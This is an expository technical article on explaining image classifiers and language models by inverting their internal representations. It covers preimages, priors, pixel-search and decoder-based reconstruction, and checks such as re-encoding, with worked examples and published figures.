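# Explaining what a trained classifier has learned by reconstructing and sampling its inputs

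## What it means to reconstruct an input from a classifier's internal state

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic governed by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights: it repeatedly runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights slightly towards values that give the right labels. The finished network can be very accurate even if nobody, including its makers, can tell from the weights which properties of a picture the label depends on.

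Researchers use a method called inversion, which takes the numbers a network has computed partway through for one picture and works out which other pictures would have produced the same numbers. By that point, the network has preserved whatever those pictures have in common and discarded whatever varies among them. Researchers inverted small networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and have since applied the idea to large image classifiers and language models.

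### From pixels to logits

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list from it, which goes to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for an input is that input's representation at that layer.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) studies a close copy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom in image recognition. Its input is a picture of 227 by 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 154,587 numbers. The network processes these numbers in twenty small steps. Convolutions compare every patch of the picture with a set of learned patterns, rectifiers (ReLUs) replace negative numbers with zero, and pooling steps keep only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. Near the end, the representation is down to 4,096 numbers.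 The last step leaves 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used as training data. The softmax formula then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities that add up to one.

A classifier's internal state can be expected to lose detail from the input because training scores the network only on its labels. Two photographs of the same dog, one in sunshine and one in shade, should get the same label, so the network can discard the lighting without doing worse at the task. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the task does not require the features to preserve the image. The network's design also removes some detail. A rectifier erases the size of every negative number, and pooling deliberately blurs positions, because a dog in the left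 half of the picture is still a dog. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2018) describes the discarding of irrelevant detail as conventional wisdom, but adds that exactly what survives at each layer is generally unknown.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because training does not reward keeping the lighting but does not penalize it either. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to representations from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier of the same general type as AlexNet, until their correlation with the original representations fell to about 0.3. The pictures reconstructed from these noisy representations still correlated with the original pictures at 0.9 or better. They found similar behaviour in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers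 of CLIP, two image networks that are not trained to name classes. The expectation that information is lost is therefore often wrong for early and middle layers, and it needs checking layer by layer.

### Preimages and invariances

Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into a representation h. The preimage of h is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) = h. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the representation the same or nearly the same. If the representation stays exactly the same, the changed input is in the same preimage as the original.

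Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, worked out what preimages look like for a single layer with rectifiers. Each output number above zero fixes one exact linear condition on the input. Each output number equal to zero is much less informative: the input could lie anywhere on one side of a dividing plane. The preimage is whatever satisfies all the conditions together, and it can be a whole region of inputs, a single input, or empty. (Empty is worth remembering. An arbitrary list of numbers need not be the representation of anything.)

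For a complete classifier, preimages must be enormous on average. If each colour value takes 8 bits, there are 2^1,236,696 possible pictures of AlexNet's input size, but a thousand logits stored at 32 bits each allow at most 2^32,000 combinations. On average, at least 2^1,204,696 pictures therefore share each combination that occurs, and nearly all of them look like television static. By contrast, numbering ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs takes only 21 bits, so there are more than enough logit combinations for each photograph to have its own.

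The exact definition of a preimage is awkward to use because two real inputs hardly ever produce the same numbers, even when the difference between them is negligible. Language models are the extreme case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models with random starting weights and ordinary gradient-descent training, two different prompts lead to different internal states with probability one. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same state. Under the exact definition, the preimage of such a state is a single prompt, and the representation has lost no information about the input.

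That result is correct and yet nearly useless for explaining what a representation is about, because a difference in the sixth decimal place counts for as much as a large one. The usual remedy is a tolerance. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the preimage as every input whose representation lies within a stated distance of the target:

$$\{x : D(f(x), h) \le \varepsilon\}$$

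Here D is a measure of distance, for example the straight-line distance divided by the length of the target vector, and ε is the tolerance, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.1 in a character-counting task. They allow a tolerance because later layers can use a large change in the representation much more easily than a tiny one. But the researcher has to choose its value. Huang and colleagues varied ε and settled on values at which the inputs in the set shared some coherent property. This is sensible, but it leaves room for researchers to find what they hoped to find. Any claim that a layer "keeps" or "loses" something depends on the distance measure and the tolerance, and should state both.

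### What the prior adds

Given a representation, some members of its preimage are far more plausible than others. A prior is an assumption about plausibility made before anyone looks at the representation: a number p(x) for each input, high for things like photographs and low for static. Bayes' rule combines the two. Since f always gives the same output for the same input, the probability of h given x is 1 if x is in the preimage and 0 if it is not, and the rule reduces to

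$$p(x \mid h) \propto p(x) \ \text{ for } x \text{ in the preimage of } h, \qquad p(x \mid h) = 0 \ \text{ elsewhere.}$$

The classifier's internal state determines which inputs are possible, and the prior determines how probable each of them is. Every reconstruction method approximates this relation in some way, so every reconstructed image combines information the classifier kept with detail supplied by the prior.

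Reconstruction needs a prior because, among the inputs that match a given internal state, images that look like static far outnumber natural ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, restrict the search to natural-looking images for this reason, noting that a classifier's behaviour is more or less unspecified outside the kind of image it trained on. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, likewise want only the matching inputs that are likely under the training data. A researcher can write the prior by hand (for instance, "neighbouring pixels tend to be similar") or train a second network to learn one from examples.

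A learned prior can make a reconstruction misleading by adding details that the representation does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, computed several traditional image descriptors from greyscale pictures and trained a network to turn the descriptors back into colour pictures. The descriptors contained no colour, yet grass, trees, sky and sea often came out in the right colours. The network had recognised grass by its texture and filled in green because grass in its training pictures was green. It occasionally gave objects the wrong colour, and in one example it left people partly grey.

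Rombach and colleagues suggest drawing several reconstructions from the same representation and treating the features that stay constant as preserved and those that change as discarded. This is a good rule, but the grass would be green in every reconstruction, so its colour would count as preserved. In a statistical sense that is correct, because knowing the texture reduces uncertainty about the colour. The rule cannot show, however, that the representation responds to colour. Testing that would mean repainting the grass purple at the same greyscale brightness, and in this case the descriptors would not change.

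### A picture with two pixels

A two-pixel picture illustrates all of this and is small enough to work out by hand. Each pixel, x1 and x2, has a brightness of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and all 16 possible pictures are equally likely. The representation is a single number, the total brightness h = x1 + x2.

| h | Preimage | Members | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 2 | 1 |
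| 2 | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | 3 | 1.58 |
| 5 | (2,3), (3,2) | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | (3,3) | 1 | 0 |

The value h is invariant to moving brightness from one pixel to the other. Suppose h = 3 and someone wants to reconstruct the picture from it.

A search tries out pictures and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose a picture has two pixels with whole-number values, x1 and x2, and the search minimises (x1 + x2 − 3)² + λ(x1 − x2)². The first term penalises a wrong total, and the second, with weight λ, is a handwritten prior that favours smooth pictures. For a small positive λ, (1,2) and (2,1) tie for best. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) makes the general point that matching the target leaves a whole class of equivalent inputs, so the starting point and the prior determine which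 one the search returns. If λ goes above 1, the prior outweighs the match to the representation, and the best pictures become (1,1) and (2,2), which are perfectly smooth but have the wrong total.

A decoder is a second network trained on many pairs of pictures and representations to map the representation back to the picture. If its training penalises squared error, its best output for h = 3 is the average of the four members of the preimage, (1.5, 1.5). The squared error of that output averages 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2), but no pixel can have a brightness of 1.5. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this average the expected pre-image, and in real pictures it looks blurred wherever the members of the preimage differ.

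A sampler draws pictures at random in proportion to p(x|h), so each of the four pictures here has probability 1/4. After a dozen draws, it is clear that the total stays the same while the split between the pixels varies.

*Optimal Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Zhang, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reconstruct an input from linear measurements: taking the mean of p(x|h), taking its mode (highest point), or drawing a random sample from it. All three are valid answers to the same inverse problem, but they can give different results. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the plausible points lie along a closed curve and the measurement gives one coordinate. Each random sample falls on the curve, but the mean can fall off it, where no point is plausible.

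The samples also depend heavily on the prior. Suppose smooth pictures are more common, and each extra step of difference between the two pixels halves a picture's probability. The representation and the four members of the preimage of 3 stay the same, but the probabilities are now 0.4 each for (1,2) and (2,1), and 0.1 each for (0,3) and (3,0). A sampler would return a smooth picture four times out of five, so someone who looked only at the samples might conclude that the network encodes smoothness, when it encodes only the total.

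### Measuring what is left

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: the average number of yes-or-no questions, roughly, that it takes to pin something down. With 16 equally likely pictures, H(x) = 4 bits. The uncertainty that remains once h is known, H(x|h), is the last column of the table averaged over how often each value of h occurs:

$$H(x \mid h) = \tfrac{1}{16}\left(2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 \cdot \log_2 3 + 4 \cdot 2\right) \approx 1.34 \text{ bits}$$

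The mutual information, I(x;h) = H(x) − H(x|h), is about 2.66 bits. This is the average amount of information the representation carries about the picture, and the amount varies with h. When h = 0, the picture is determined exactly, but when h = 3, two of the original four bits of uncertainty remain.

Suppose one more layer turns the total into a label, "bright" for 4 or more and "dark" otherwise. Six pictures are bright and ten are dark, and the mutual information between picture and label is about 0.95 bits. The information about the picture therefore falls from 4 bits to 2.66 to 0.95 across the layers. It can't increase at a later layer, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The total also distinguishes a 1 from a 2, which makes no difference to the label, so a layer can hold information that the classifier doesn't use.

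Nash and colleagues warn that if pixel values could be any real number, a deterministic network would in general have infinite mutual information with its input, making the measure useless without added noise or rounding. Digital images avoid this problem because their pixels take a finite set of values. But mutual information still counts every distinction in a representation, however small, including the differences in the sixth decimal place that make language models invertible in theory.

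### Sensitivity and excitation are different matters

Two better-known kinds of explanation also produce pictures from a classifier, and it is easy to mistake them for reconstructions.

A saliency map scores each part of one particular input by its influence on the output. The simplest version is the gradient: how much the output changes for a small change in each pixel. For h = x1 + x2 the gradient is (1,1), and it is (1,1) for every picture, whether (0,3), (2,1) or (3,3). This is true and useful. It shows that both pixels matter equally, and even that raising one while lowering the other will cancel out. But it does not contain the brightness of either pixel. Shu puts the general distinction this way: a gradient carries a sensitivity signal backwards through the network, and such a signal is not an estimate of the state that the network was in. (In a real classifier the gradient does differ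 from picture to picture, so it also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input.)

Feature visualisation creates an input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Maximising h gives (3,3), with a total of 6. This correctly shows that bright pixels raise the unit's activation, but it doesn't describe the pictures that gave a total of 3, since none of them has both pixels at full brightness.

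Mahendran and Vedaldi use the same search procedure and priors for inversion and feature visualisation, changing only the score. For inversion, the score penalises distance to a target representation. For feature visualisation, it rewards the size of one component of the representation. The resulting images can look alike, but inversion shows what information a representation holds about an input, while feature visualisation shows what input a unit responds to most. Only the saliency map shows which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to.

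### Checking a reconstruction by re-encoding it

The re-encoding check passes a reconstruction back through the classifier and measures how far its representation lies from the target. It takes little compute and works on any reconstruction, however it was produced. The over-smoothed search result fails the check because (1,1) has a total of 2 and the target was 3.

The re-encoding check does not catch everything. The impossible picture (1.5, 1.5) passes, with a total of exactly 3, but only because the representation in this example is a plain sum, and the average of several inputs with the same sum also has that sum. If the representation were the difference |x1 − x2|, the preimage of 3 would be (0,3) and (3,0). Their average is still (1.5, 1.5), but it re-encodes to 0 and fails. Deep networks are nonlinear, so averages usually fail to some degree. Perera and colleagues demonstrate this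 on ConvNeXt, a 2022 image classifier. Their method builds up a picture in steps, and in theory a single step returns an average while many steps return a sample. The one-step pictures were closer to the originals pixel by pixel (a signal-to-noise score of 21.87 decibels, against 20.78 for twenty steps), but their representations were twice as far from the target (a cosine distance of 0.105, against 0.052). A reconstruction can therefore be closer to the original pixel by pixel while matching the representation less well, and the match to the representation matters more for explaining a classifier.

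How closely a reconstruction matches the original also depends on the layer at which one compares them. *FeatInv* (2025), which steers an image generator with a classifier's features, reports that for two modern networks, top-five predictions matched for at least 94% of reconstructions, while the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed features was only above 0.57 (1 would be perfect agreement in direction). Matching the predictions is much easier than matching the representation, so a check on predictions alone is weaker evidence that the reconstruction matches the internal state.

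*Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) turns the re-encoding check into a requirement called reflexive consistency, which means that encoding, inverting and encoding again must give the same result as encoding once. The paper introduces networks that satisfy this requirement by construction. In one experiment, photographs are generated from only 1,000 logits. The paper describes each photograph as one sample from the preimage, so its logits must match the original's but its pixels need not. When such a network stands in for an existing classifier, the guarantee covers only the stand-in, so the reconstruction still has to be re-encoded with the existing classifier.

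Even if every reconstruction scores perfectly, the samples may not represent the whole preimage. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between correctness and completeness. They check whether each sample belongs to the preimage by re-encoding it. Completeness is harder to establish, and in one small task they verified it by listing the possible inputs. The two-pixel search is correct but incomplete. It always returns (1,2) or (2,1), both of which pass the check, so anyone who trusted it would wrongly conclude that h = 3 rules out a picture with one black pixel and one white one.

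## Searching pixel by pixel for an image that matches a layer

A computer can score all 16 two-pixel pictures and keep the best, but AlexNet's input allows far too many pictures for that, so the search has to start from one picture and improve it in small steps. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this search to a large modern classifier and added a hand-designed prior that favours natural-looking pictures.

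### The score and the descent

Every candidate picture x gets a score, and lower is better:

$$\frac{\lVert f(\sigma x) - h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha \;+\; \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's representation and the target h, divided by the squared length of h so that layers with large and small numbers are comparable. (The constant σ is the average length of a natural picture. It lets the search work with small values of x and scale them up before the network processes them.)

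The second term, the alpha-norm, keeps pixel values in a sensible range by penalizing extreme values heavily and ordinary ones very little. Mahendran and Vedaldi set α to 6, so doubling a pixel's distance from the average multiplies its penalty by 64.

The third term is the total-variation penalty, which compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. With β = 1, the penalty for going from dark to light is the same for one jump as for many small steps, and the reconstructions had isolated spikes. With β = 2, a jump of 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten steps of 1 add only 10. This removes the spikes but also blurs real edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted this blurring and used β = 2.

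The procedure first runs a photograph through the network and stores its representation at one layer, which is the only information about the photograph that the search uses. The search fills x with random noise, runs it through the network, and uses backpropagation to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score. Ordinary training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Each update combines the latest gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones (momentum, with a factor of 0.9). After a few hundred updates, the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until the score levels off.

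### Twenty layers, three penalties

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the network's 20 layers for 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the network had not trained on. They did this three times, with the smoothness weight λ_V at 0.5, 5 and 50. The table gives the distance between the reconstruction's representation and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs from the set. At 100%, a reconstruction would match no better than an unrelated photograph. Bold marks the weight they chose for each layer.

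| Layer | Weak (0.5) | Medium (5) | Strong (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| relu1 | **11.3** | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| norm1 | **20.3** | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| relu2 | **12.9** | 17.4 | 32.8 |
| pool2 | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| norm2 | 15.9 | **18.4** | 32.4 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| relu3 | 16.5 | **15.1** | 26.9 |
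| conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| relu4 | 13.8 | **14.0** | 23.9 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| relu5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | **20.1** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| relu6 | 15.8 | 13.7 | **18.7** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| relu7 | 10.5 | 10.8 | **15.5** |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

(The "norm" layers rescale activations, and in the "fc", or fully connected, layers every output depends on the whole picture. The last row, fc8, is the logits.)

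The logits have the smallest error in every column, 5.3% under the weak penalty and 8.5% under the strong one, but their reconstructions look least like the photographs. The error measures how far the reconstruction's representation is from the photograph's, and 1,000 logits are easier to match than the 290,400 numbers in conv1. A low error therefore doesn't mean that the layer preserves the image.

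Reconstructions from the first few layers are nearly copies of the photograph. Those from the remaining convolutional layers are fuzzier but still recognisable. The biggest change comes at the fully connected layers, where the search returns parts like those in the photograph but in a different arrangement. For one photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from relu7 and fc8 showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Those layers contain much more information about what the flamingo's parts look like than about where they are.

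In an extended version published in 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the experiment on deeper networks. In VGG-VD-16, a 16-layer classifier, several reconstructions of one abstract painting shared its texture but differed in the positions of corners, the directions of edges and the colours of patches. A monkey's eye was reconstructed about 20% larger than in the photograph.

### How much of the picture comes from the penalty

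The recognisable flamingo parts depend on the strong penalty. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used a much weaker one, the search still matched the representation very accurately, but the results barely resembled natural images. They concluded that such networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural pictures whose representations are nearly the same as the real image's.

The table shows that the strong penalty gives a worse match than the weak one in each of the last eight layers. At conv5, it raises the error from 12.6% to 25.7%. Mahendran and Vedaldi still used the strong penalty for the late layers because they wanted pictures that people could interpret, so the pictures they published for those layers are not the best matches the search could find.

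The flamingo parts in the reconstruction have to come from the representation, because the penalty favours pictures without them. Adding a penalty λR(x) to the score amounts to assuming a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). The most probable picture under this prior is an almost featureless grey, and a random sample from it would look like clouds, with no necks or beaks. The penalty picks a smooth picture from a set of matches that consists almost entirely of static. The reconstruction therefore supports the claim that, among smooth pictures, the ones that match this representation contain flamingo parts in no fixed arrangement. It gives no reason to think that a picture must contain a flamingo to match.

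In the extended version of their paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how the penalty affects legibility. Thirteen people compared pairs of reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one or a strong one, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. At each of the four layers tested, at least one penalty beat no penalty, and the strong penalty did best for the deepest layer. This test didn't measure fidelity to the network, but a separate check was more reassuring on that point. With a suitable penalty, the network usually assigned more than 80% of reconstructions to the same class as the original.

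Mahendran and Vedaldi also restarted the search 24 times for each of 24 photographs. Except under the strongest penalty, the errors varied very little between restarts (standard deviation about 0.02 or less). The different-looking pictures were therefore about equally good matches, and their differences probably reflect real invariances. Features that all the restarts share are harder to interpret, because every restart used the same penalty. For example, some late-layer reconstructions had large green regions. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute these to the network because the penalty treats all three colour channels alike.

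*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) provides a control by inverting an untrained VGG network with random weights. Its reconstructions had smaller errors than those from the trained VGG, and they were better after 100 iterations than the trained network's were after 2,000. The search could rarely recover even contours from the trained network's fifth pooling layer. Convolutions evidently preserve a lot of detail by default, so a faithful reconstruction from an early layer is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned. Missing details are more informative, although the slower search on the trained network suggests that some may be missing because the optimisation failed to recover them.

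Stronger priors bring a different risk, because they can make a picture more plausible while changing the identity, pose or layout of what it shows. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decoding pictures from brain recordings, illustrates this by inverting the same image features in three ways: adjusting bare pixels, adjusting the weights of an untrained image-generating network, and guiding a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The comparison covers only four images, selected partly because they reconstructed well, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

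Despite all this, smoothness penalties are still used. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses a total-variation penalty of weight 2 to inspect a new image encoder. Its search starts with an image of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it in stages to 224 by 224, randomly shifting it by up to 32 pixels along the way. These random shifts, known as jitter, tend to give crisper results. Shu, who proposes source-grounded inversion as an alternative, lists the path of the descent among the factors that determine which matching image the search produces.

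### Robust classifiers, which need no image penalty

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue that using a prior in the search makes the result not fully faithful to the model. They removed the prior and changed the classifier instead.

Their classifiers were ResNet-50s, 50-layer image networks, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training:

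$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ is the weights, L is the classification error and δ is a small change to the picture. For each picture, training takes seven gradient steps to search for the change that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to give the right label despite it. Engstrom and colleagues set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this changes each value by less than 1% of that range.

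The search started from noise or an unrelated photograph and took 10,000 steps to minimise the distance to the target's representation at the last layer before the logits, with no smoothness term. With a standard classifier, the resulting image matched the target's representation but still looked almost exactly like the starting photograph. With a robust classifier, the result resembled the target regardless of the starting image, even when the target was an object from a class outside the training data or a structured random pattern.

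Adversarial training affects a classifier well beyond the small changes used in the training. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the search could move from its starting photograph. With the standard classifier, the search found a close match within a short distance, but with the robust one it found none until the limit was far larger than 3, the maximum size of the changes used in training.

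This is an advance on hand-made penalties, but it moves the prior from the search into the training, as the paper's title indicates. The resulting pictures describe the robust classifier, which is a different and less accurate network. On ImageNet it labels 57.90% of test pictures correctly, against 76.13% for the standard ResNet-50, though under attack it labels 35.16% correctly, against 0.13%. Explaining the standard classifier still means accounting for its late representation, which barely separates two photographs that look nothing alike once the search has slightly altered one of them. Experiments with model metamers also run this search without an image prior, and then test the results on people.

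### Inverting representations after adding noise

The search has since been used to measure how far a representation can move before the input becomes unrecoverable. Onoo and colleagues, whose noise experiments on VGG19 appeared earlier, tested 64 ImageNet photographs at ten noise levels, with 10,000 steps of inversion each. Their measure, "representation size", is the largest correlation distance (one minus the correlation) between the noisy and original representations at which the reconstruction still lies within 0.1 of the original picture.

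Instead of a smoothness penalty, they used a deep image prior, an untrained convolutional network that generates the picture while the search adjusts the network's weights. Such a network produces smooth, structured pictures much more readily than static, so it might remove the noise without the classifier's help. To test this, they added noise directly to the pixels and ran the same procedure without the classifier. The first row below shows the result. The middle column follows from VGG19's design.

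| Where the noise went | Numbers in the representation | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no classifier | 150,528 | 0.32 ± 0.047 |
| conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 ± 0.024 |
| conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 ± 0.046 |
| conv3_1 | 802,816 | 0.73 ± 0.093 |
| conv4_1 | 401,408 | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

The prior removes a fair amount of noise, but far too little to account for the results from the first three layers. The likely explanation is redundancy, since the first layer describes each colour value with about 21 numbers, and independent errors in them largely cancel. By conv4_1 the result is hard to tell from that of the prior alone, and by conv5_1 it falls below it.

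Onoo and colleagues also found a representation size of zero at every layer for pictures of pure static, and took this as a sign that the measure depends on the kind of input. That may be right, but a generator that is poor at producing static would give the same result.

Text needs a modified search because words can't change by small amounts. For each position, the search keeps a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and runs the weighted blend of tokens through the language model. At the end, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Onoo and colleagues tried this on 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens. In the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m, the search recovered the text almost perfectly up to a correlation distance of 0.7. Recovery was worse in GPT-2 and some other OPT models,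 but still far better than guessing from about 50,000 tokens.

One of their examples, an announcement of a snowboarding contest in New Zealand, shows how the search itself can fail. The search got 15% of the tokens wrong when it worked from the deepest BERT layer tested without any noise, and it turned a "Black Yeti" into a white one. With a little noise added, it got only 6% wrong. Noise can't add information about the text, so at least some of the errors in the run without noise came from the search getting stuck. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a layer has discarded information.

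### Starting from an answer instead of a photograph

All of these searches take their target from a real input. A researcher can also specify the classifier's output, such as "a 7, with probability above 0.9", and look for pictures that produce it, though there is then no original to compare them with.

*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms for finding such an image. The first treats the task as solving a system of equations. It starts from a random picture, computes how each output changes with each pixel, and applies Levenberg–Marquardt, a standard root-finding method, for up to 30 iterations. It works on any architecture. They ran it on two vision transformers, ViT-tiny and DINOv3-Base, after tuning them to read MNIST handwritten digits with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%.

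The second algorithm works backwards through the network. It undoes the softmax by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean, then undoes the last activation function, which must be invertible (an ordinary rectifier is not). Next it undoes the linear layer with a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest input that would produce the required output. Many other inputs would too, because the layer's weights cancel some changes to the input. These changes make up the layer's null space. In the two-pixel picture, the null space consists of moving brightness from one pixel to the other. In a one-layer digit classifier with 784 pixels and 10 outputs, it has at least 774 dimensions. The algorithm adds a random vector from the null space, moves on to the layer below, and finally runs the finished picture forwards through the network to check it.

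Pattichis and colleagues tried this on networks of one, two and six layers, with accuracies of 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9%. Every picture they present, from either algorithm, scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. Pictures from the one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, and the rest looked like random noise. They link the increase in randomness to the network's complexity, but some of it must come from the method, since a six-layer network receives six random vectors and a one-layer network receives one. Their claim that the backward algorithm generates all possible inputs is also too strong, because the algorithm discards unstable directions and stops when a value grows too large.

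In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) trained a single generator network to produce pictures that a fixed classifier will put in a requested class, instead of searching for each picture separately. A generator that receives a plain label tends to repeat one easy picture, so they encoded the label as the position of the largest entry in a random vector, and again in a grid of zeros and ones added at a later stage. Two of the four terms in the training loss, a cross-entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, push the classifier's output towards the requested class and probabilities. The other two penalise pictures in the same batch that have similar features inside the classifier.

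On MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), the classifier gave the requested label to more than 95% of the generated pictures, even though they looked like nothing in the training data. Suhail and colleagues found that each class formed two clusters in the classifier's features. Giving more weight to one of the diversity terms produced more clusters, so the number of clusters can't be treated as a property of the classifier.

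To get pictures that did resemble the training data, they had to add requirements that the classifier be confident, give the same answer under small perturbations, and have small gradients with respect to its weights, as it would on examples it had already fitted. They also limited pixel values and penalised squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is the 2014 total-variation penalty with β = 2. In experiments with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 pictures, the resemblance weakened as the set grew.

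## Training a decoder to turn representations back into images

A decoder learns from a large set of photographs what pictures look like, then reconstructs each new one from its representation in a single pass. The classifier's weights stay fixed. By contrast, a pixel search has to start again for every picture and relies solely on a hand-written penalty to make the result look like a picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained such decoders for AlexNet in 2015. Training took up to 60 passes through ImageNet, but each reconstruction then took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search. The method needs only images and their representations, not gradients from the classifier.

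Each layer has its own decoder. The decoder for the logits passes the 1,000 numbers through three fully connected layers, arranges the result as 256 maps of 4 by 4, and doubles their width and height five times to produce a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. For each doubling, the decoder inserts zeros between a map's values and uses a learned convolution to fill the gaps.

### Why squared error produces an average

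In the two-pixel example, a decoder trained on squared error returned the average of the preimage. A short calculation shows that this holds for any representation h. Take all the natural pictures that share h, weight each by its plausibility, and call their average m. If the decoder returns the picture c for that h, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - c \rVert^2 \mid h\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - m \rVert^2 \mid h\right] + \lVert m - c \rVert^2$$

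The decoder's output c does not affect E[‖x − m‖² | h], the spread of the preimage around its average m. Training can reduce only ‖m − c‖², which is zero when c = m.

Blur in the average of a preimage shows which variations the layer ignores. Suppose the pictures in a preimage all contain an edge between black and white, but the edge can lie at any of ten neighbouring positions. Their average is a ramp about ten pixels wide, and the width of the ramp gives the range of positions that the layer doesn't distinguish. An edge that is in the same position in every picture stays sharp. Colours are averaged too, so an object that is red in half the preimage and green in the other half comes out olive. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore interpret the amount of blur as the layer's degree of invariance.

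The reading holds exactly only for a perfect decoder, because a decoder that is too small or poorly trained also blurs. As a control, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same architecture, adjusting AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. From the higher layers, the autoencoders' errors were much lower than those of decoders trained with AlexNet's weights fixed, and from the fifth convolutional layer they reproduced the picture almost perfectly. Since the same architecture can preserve the detail, most of the blur at that depth must come from what AlexNet learned in order to classify. From the first layer, however, the autoencoder's error was also high. Dosovitskiy and Brox attributed this to AlexNet's design, which moves its first filters across the picture in steps of four pixels and then pools the results, so blur in a reconstruction from that layer is not evidence of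 what the classifier learned.

Squared error has the same effect wherever several answers are possible. *VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes this in video forecasting, where a model trained with squared error averages over the possible futures, and its forecasts are worst when the preceding clip is short.

### What AlexNet's layers keep

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the distance between each reconstruction and its original as a percentage of the average distance between two different photographs. In their notation, CONV5 includes the pooling step after the fifth convolution, FC6 and FC7 include their rectifiers, and FC8 is the logits. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resemble the input, with fine detail gradually disappearing. Quality drops sharply between CONV5 and FC6, where they report that the error roughly doubles. Their follow-up paper, *Generating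 Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), shows a somewhat smaller jump, listing errors for the 2015 decoders of 35% at CONV5, 51% at FC6, 56% at FC7 and 58% at FC8.

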